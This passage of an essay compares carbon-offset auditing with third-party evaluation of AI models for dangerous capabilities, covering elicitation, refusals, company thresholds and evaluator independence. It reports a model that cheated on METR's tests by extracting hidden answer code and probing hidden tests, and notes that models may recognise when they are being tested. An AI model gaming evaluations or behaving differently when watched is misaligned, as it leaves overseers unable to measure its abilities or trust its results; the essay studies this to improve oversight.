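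The raters in the model are assumed to be honest, but complexity also makes it easier to pressure those who aren't. When the guidelines for rating an asset are simple, agencies must all rate it the same way, so a client has little to ask for. Skreta and Veldkamp point out that once the rating depends on judgment, an agency can legally reach many different conclusions. They say that shopping and client pressure can each inflate ratings, so fixing only one is unlikely to solve the problem. Randomly assigning auditors would prevent shopping for the first audit, but a registry would also have to stop developers from withdrawing and applying again.

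This also helps answer the comparison with food inspections in Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* (2025). Sellers had been paying for credit ratings since the 1970s, yet upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp suggest that the conflict of interest had always existed but did little harm until assets became complex. If they are right, client payment may work tolerably well for checking a restaurant's fridge temperature but badly for judging whether a forest would have disappeared.

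They note that in the ratings crisis, complex securities defaulted significantly more often than simple corporate bonds with the same rating, as their theory predicts. This doesn't prove the theory, because agencies could also have made an honest mistake that affected all complex securities at once, such as underestimating how many mortgages would fail together.

Carbon developers also have less opportunity to shop around than the banks did. A bank could compare several ratings before publishing one and, according to a newspaper article that Skreta and Veldkamp quote, paid an agency only if it delivered the rating the bank wanted. A developer who tries a second auditor must pay and wait for another audit, and the shortage of auditors may leave few others to try.

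Developers can avoid most of this cost by choosing an auditor with a lenient reputation from the start. This works only if some firms are consistently more lenient than others, as the Joint Implementation figures suggest they were. Nobody knows how many developers switch after a refusal.

### Why mistakes seldom catch up with the auditor

Credit ratings differ most from carbon audits in what happens after a bad decision. A bond either pays or defaults, so if an agency predicts that 1% of a group of bonds will default and 20% do, everyone can see that the ratings were wrong. Investors who lost money also have a reason to find out why. This feedback still came too late to prevent the crisis.

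A carbon credit can't default in this way. Credits from a wind farm that investors would have built anyway look like any others. In the illustrative market, a buyer who compared the lenient auditor's 83 approved projects with the disinterested auditor's 40 would find the same kind of paperwork in both sets. The buyer wouldn't learn from any later event that 23% of the lenient auditor's approved projects are sound, compared with 40% of the disinterested auditor's.

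Studies that look back at many projects come years after the approvals and seldom show which ones were wrong. An auditor can usually answer that the project followed the rules in force at the time and that the registry is responsible for the credits. A buyer who wanted to hold an auditor liable would probably have to show that a particular project wasn't additional and that a careful auditor would have noticed.

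Auditors get feedback from registries. Verra says its staff often find problems in the audits they review, and that auditors must then address them. Together with Verra's scorecard, these reviews should catch arithmetic mistakes and missing documents. But Verra can't check whether a forest would have been cut down without the project, so an auditor could score well for years while approving baselines that were far too high.

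Without feedback, honest auditors also have little chance to learn. In the third experiment by Moore and colleagues, advisers could bet that their private valuation was within USD 1.5 million of the experts' figure. Of all the advisers, 57% took the bet but only 25% were that close, and those who bet were not reliably the ones who were right. The researchers could check each valuation against the experts' figure, but nobody can check a carbon auditor's additionality judgments this way. Twenty years of making them may leave the auditor more confident but no more accurate.

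Auditors get commercial feedback much sooner. Colorado State University's *Auditors’ leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests* describes a study of financial auditing by Elizabeth Cowle and a co-author, who found that audit firms issuing many critical opinions on clients' internal controls grew more slowly than firms issuing fewer. Strict firms may differ in other ways that slow their growth, and nobody has published a similar study of carbon auditors. But if carbon developers react as the audited companies seem to, an auditor will quickly learn that strictness loses business, even if it never learns that leniency produced worthless credits.

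Investors and carbon buyers also react differently once they learn that approvals are unreliable. Skreta and Veldkamp say that inflated ratings can raise an asset's price only if buyers don't know what the sellers and agencies are doing. An investor who knows will pay less, because a bad bond loses money. But a refinery in California that suspects its credits are worthless can still count each one as a full tonne towards its legal obligation. Companies that buy voluntarily have more reason to be careful, but mostly about the kinds of credit that journalists have already exposed.

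The Berlin fraud investigation and Verra's suspensions over the Chinese rice projects mostly concerned facts that someone could check. An auditing firm that wants to avoid trouble therefore has good reason to count stoves and measure fields more carefully, but much less reason to question a baseline.

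## Certifying that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability

A carbon auditor has to judge what would have happened to a forest without the offset project. An evaluator who tests whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon can run the model itself, as often as time and money allow. That removes much of what makes baselines hard to verify. The incentives are more alike, because AI developers usually choose who tests their models and control what the testers see. Testing for the absence of a capability is also difficult because no number of failed attempts can prove that a model lacks it.

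*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI from food safety, aviation, financial audits and other fields. Nobody appears to have published a comparison with carbon offsets, so critics have had no chance to test this one.

### What a failed test shows

Developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, and often argue that a model is safe because it lacks them. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), it was the main argument developers gave at the time that their systems couldn't cause a catastrophe.

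*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes how a full version would work. A red team, made up of experts who play the attackers, works out how someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe if the developer removed every restriction. The team then designs "proxy tasks" that any model capable of the attacks could also do. The developer trains the model on these tasks, for example with human demonstrations, and shows that it still fails.

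The argument holds only if the red team is about as inventive as real attackers and the training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has. The model must also not gain the ability later, through further learning or changes to the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument for a widely used model, with the caveat that it might not be sound even for near-future systems.

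If a model writes a program that breaks into a computer, the evaluator needs none of these assumptions to conclude that it can. If it fails, the evaluator learns only that these prompts and tools didn't bring out the ability. Brundage and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in penetration testing, where a company pays experts to try to break into its systems. An easy break-in shows that the defences are weak, but a failed attempt doesn't show that a hostile state would fail too.

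A model that fails many times in a row may still succeed on rare occasions. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts, on average, has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. A user who makes 500 attempts with the same model has a 99% chance of at least one success.

A larger uncertainty usually comes from elicitation, the effort made by prompting, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do. Suppose an evaluator thinks before testing that there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain capability. How far a failed test should lower that figure depends on how likely the test was to find the capability:

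| Chance that the test finds the capability if the model has it | Chance that the model has it after a failed test |
|---|---|
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

A quick test barely changes the evaluator's opinion. Nobody can observe the figure in the first column, which depends on how long the evaluators try, which tools they give the model and whether they train it for the task. A result can also go out of date if a later update or better software around the model supplies what was missing. A model's failure on a test means little unless the model behaves as it would in normal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

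A refusal is even weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability, because a model that declines to answer may still be able to. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) groups training a model to refuse with the claim that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Tests of refusal can't support that claim, because someone with access to the model may be able to train it to stop refusing.

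A model's refusals can also change without anyone outside the company modifying it. SecureBio, a group that tests AI models for biological risks, regularly tests released models on 542 biology prompts. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports steady results for most models over about a month, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. The model's knowledge of biology may not have changed in that time.

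### How the task differs from checking a baseline

A second team can test the same AI model, whereas a second carbon auditor can only offer another guess at the baseline. In the example, two teams work independently, and each has a 50% chance of finding the capability if it exists. If neither finds it, the probability that the model has it falls from 30% to about 10%, compared with 18% after one team. The second team adds little if it uses the first team's prompts and tools.

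Auditors can determine whether a model can write a working attack program by examining only the model. Some thresholds, however, require a counterfactual. To judge whether a model would "significantly help" someone make a weapon, auditors have to compare what that person could do with and without it.

Researchers can study this kind of help much better than a forest baseline. They can give the model to a randomly chosen half of the volunteers and compare how the two halves do, as the Uganda trial did with payments to villages. But the volunteers can attempt only harmless stand-ins for the real task, so the evaluator still has to judge what the result means for an actual weapon.

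A false claim that a model lacks a capability can also be exposed later if the model displays that capability, whereas a worthless carbon credit will always look like any other. Evaluators therefore have a chance to learn from their mistakes and build a record that others can judge. This feedback is incomplete, because criminals who get useful help from a model won't announce it, and for some weapons the first public sign might be an attack. If someone draws out the capability a year later with better tools, the evaluator can also say that the original finding was right at the time.

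Adverse selection has no close equivalent in this task, since a finding about one model doesn't become less accurate because other developers stayed away.

### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company policy, sets levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

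On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for an upcoming model, Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) calls the evidence preliminary, but the company had already paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules.

Under this wording, the developer must either show that the capability is absent or take precautions. Auditors in carbon markets, by contrast, tend to approve a baseline if they can't show that it is wrong.

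By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that grew harder as the model passed them. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, so the benchmark couldn't show the limit of its ability, and the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. OpenAI then built a test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file.

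These successes prove more than any number of failures could, but they don't quite match the definition, which refers to "many" critical systems. The expert tests that OpenAI describes involved a browser and an operating system, so OpenAI had to extrapolate, and it did so in the cautious direction. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with extra safeguards.

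### Anthropic's finding on novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

In its online Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1, so it assumes that its leading models do, but it concludes that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2. Opus 5.5 performed much like the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1, and experts found that it still had that model's weaknesses. It struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without the right expertise didn't notice.

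These weaknesses are better evidence than a list of failed tests, because they explain the failures and testers can look for them in the next model. But some may depend on elicitation. Software that gave the model full papers might reduce its reliance on abstracts, and a well-funded weapons programme might employ someone who could catch some of the errors. The lack of new ideas is probably the strongest of the three reasons, since better tools are less likely to fix it.

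Anthropic also judges some models by comparing them with others. It ran only automated tests for these risks on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and placed it below CB-2 because it seemed less capable in this area than models already placed there. That is reasonable if the models rank in the same order on every relevant task, but Haiku beat Mythos 5.1 on part of a test about RNA. If Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5.1, the error could carry over to Haiku, much as one wrong regional average in California affected every project that used it.

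Outsiders can't easily repeat the most important tests. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the finding on Mythos 5.1 and points out that the finding depends on evaluations that take a lot of work by human experts. In the Transparency Hub's summary of Opus 5.5, Anthropic says that outside testing supported its finding on AI research but mentions no such support for the finding on novel weapons.

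Anthropic has changed its risk threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, explains that the description of the risk used to cover significant help to people who want to make novel weapons, but now covers only a model that can substitute for scarce, world-leading human experts. He noticed the change in May's documents for an earlier model. He objects that Anthropic called it a clarification in the system card, but correctly called it a revision in the policy.

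He is right that the new threshold is harder to reach, and the difference may already have mattered. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it placed the model below CB-2 but said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That sounds close to the older wording. The revision could still be justified if a shortage of top experts is what prevents such attacks, but Mowshowitz doubts that this is the only obstacle. "Below CB-2" may therefore not mean the same thing in two different documents.

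Anthropic's claim about AI research is easier to check. The company says that a model able to replace its research staff would probably score at least 85% on an internal test built from real engineering problems, and that Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. An outsider can still doubt the 85% threshold, but if a later model scored 90%, Anthropic would have to change its conclusion or explain why the test was wrong. In July, Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 5* that models had maxed out Anthropic's tests of autonomy and that the company was relying on impressions, but models still have room to improve on this test.

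### Three measurements of one model

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it exploited its submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR got a different result depending on how it counted these attempts:

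| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As successes | Over 270 | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removed all data for several of the long tasks that reveal the most about a strong model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a scale that shows 130 pounds when you're barefoot and over 3,000 in boots.

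The figures measure different things, and which one matters depends on the claim. A model's ability to exploit the software around it may matter a great deal to someone worried about break-ins, but someone asking whether it could replace a researcher needs to know if it can do the work it was given. The usual rule counts a cheating attempt as a failure, although the model might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible.

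METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI that improves itself. Its own measurement had failed, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but relying on OpenAI's scores is somewhat like a carbon auditor relying on a developer's forecasts. The difference is that METR publicly explained the problem and published all three results.

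### Who chooses the evaluator and controls access

Carbon auditors depend on project developers for fees. According to Brundage and colleagues, organisations that assess AI models are generally funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies, but they also need access to future models. AI developers take part voluntarily and negotiate the terms in confidential contracts, and evaluators may avoid findings that would put their access at risk. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that do these assessments, including METR, so they know these pressures well but would also benefit from more auditing.

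OpenAI gave METR access to the final GPT-5.6 Sol model, to a "railfree" version apparently without the usual restrictions, and to the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire. METR doesn't list permission to train the model further, which the full inability argument would require.

METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and didn't change any of its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An earlier METR report, on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, carried a similar notice.

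The right to publish matters even more for AI than for offsets. A carbon developer who tries five auditors needs only one to approve the project, but if an AI developer invites five teams, a single success disproves the claim that the capability is absent. If five independent teams each have a 50% chance of finding the capability, at least one will find it 97% of the time. Hiring more evaluators therefore makes a capability harder to hide, but only if every team can publish. Otherwise, the developer can suppress the report from a team that found the capability and release the reports from those that didn't.

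An AI evaluator also has less power than a carbon auditor. A carbon project earns nothing until an auditor approves it, while the developer of an AI model can usually release it whatever the evaluator thinks. The developer therefore has less reason to press for a favourable report, but a critical report may not stop or change the release.

Developers have a reason not to look too hard for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections, and expected the extra checks to interrupt some legitimate work. But a reputation for powerful models attracts customers, so the incentives are less one-sided than in a carbon market. The people an AI-assisted attack would harm also have reason to want strict testing, although they rarely know enough to demand it.

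Governments can fund evaluators directly. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and GBP 66 million a year, while METR has between 21 and 50 staff. They also report that tests by the UK institute and its American counterpart found safety problems that developers fixed before release. The UK institute publishes more about its methods and findings than other government bodies do.

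A publicly funded institute doesn't need to please a paying client, but public money doesn't give it a right to see a model. Where access is voluntary, it still has to stay on good terms with developers. A government that wrongly clears an AI model puts its own citizens at risk, so it has more reason to be careful than the governments in Joint Implementation, which had nothing to lose by approving worthless credits. But it may also want AI companies to invest in the country, which could make it more lenient.

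Brundage and colleagues list other ways to pay for audits, such as a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, or payment by insurers. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But some exclude harm from AI altogether, and an insurer that doesn't cover a risk has no reason to pay anyone to measure it. The paper doesn't recommend a particular payment arrangement because there is so little evidence on how well these alternatives work.

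The Gujarat experiment offers some of that evidence, and its design would transfer better to AI than to forests. A second team could repeat a random sample of an evaluator's tests, as the engineers did with chimney readings. A fund could pay a bonus to evaluators whose negative findings survived a more thorough search. Neither would reward evaluators for agreeing with one another's guesses, because if the second team found the capability, anyone with access could confirm it. Such a scheme would need many more people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred worked full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation at the start of 2026.

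### Auditing the capability or the company's policy

An auditor of an AI company can check whether the model lacks a dangerous capability, or only whether the company followed its own policy. The second is a conformity check, like most carbon audits. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic ran every test its policy calls for, compared the results with the revised CB-2 threshold and applied the right safeguards, without judging whether Opus 5.5 could help someone make a novel weapon.

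Such a check is still useful because a company under pressure to release a model might skip tests or fail to install the safeguards it promised, and an auditor can check for both. But the result depends on what the company chose to promise. Brundage and colleagues note that company policies often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and are vague about how well safeguards work. They want auditors to also assess companies against outside standards, and to choose their own tests rather than just repeat the company's.

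Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless they can't find any. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed as of January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. Requiring independent evaluation is stronger than requiring a conformity check if the evaluator can try to bring out the dangerous capability, but the exception for companies that can't find an evaluator could matter while there are so few.

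If a law or pledge requires an outside audit but doesn't specify what the auditor may do with the model, the capability will go untested. To properly test a claim that the model lacks a capability, an auditor would need a version without refusals, permission to train it further, enough time, and the right to publish the result if they elicit the capability. An auditor who receives just the company's test reports can check only the arithmetic and procedures, as the verifiers in California did.

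Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show such differences. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues say that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. They also want findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, since an update can make an audit misleading within days. If a certificate listed the version tested, the tools and training used, and the hours spent, a later evaluator could at least see what had not been tried.
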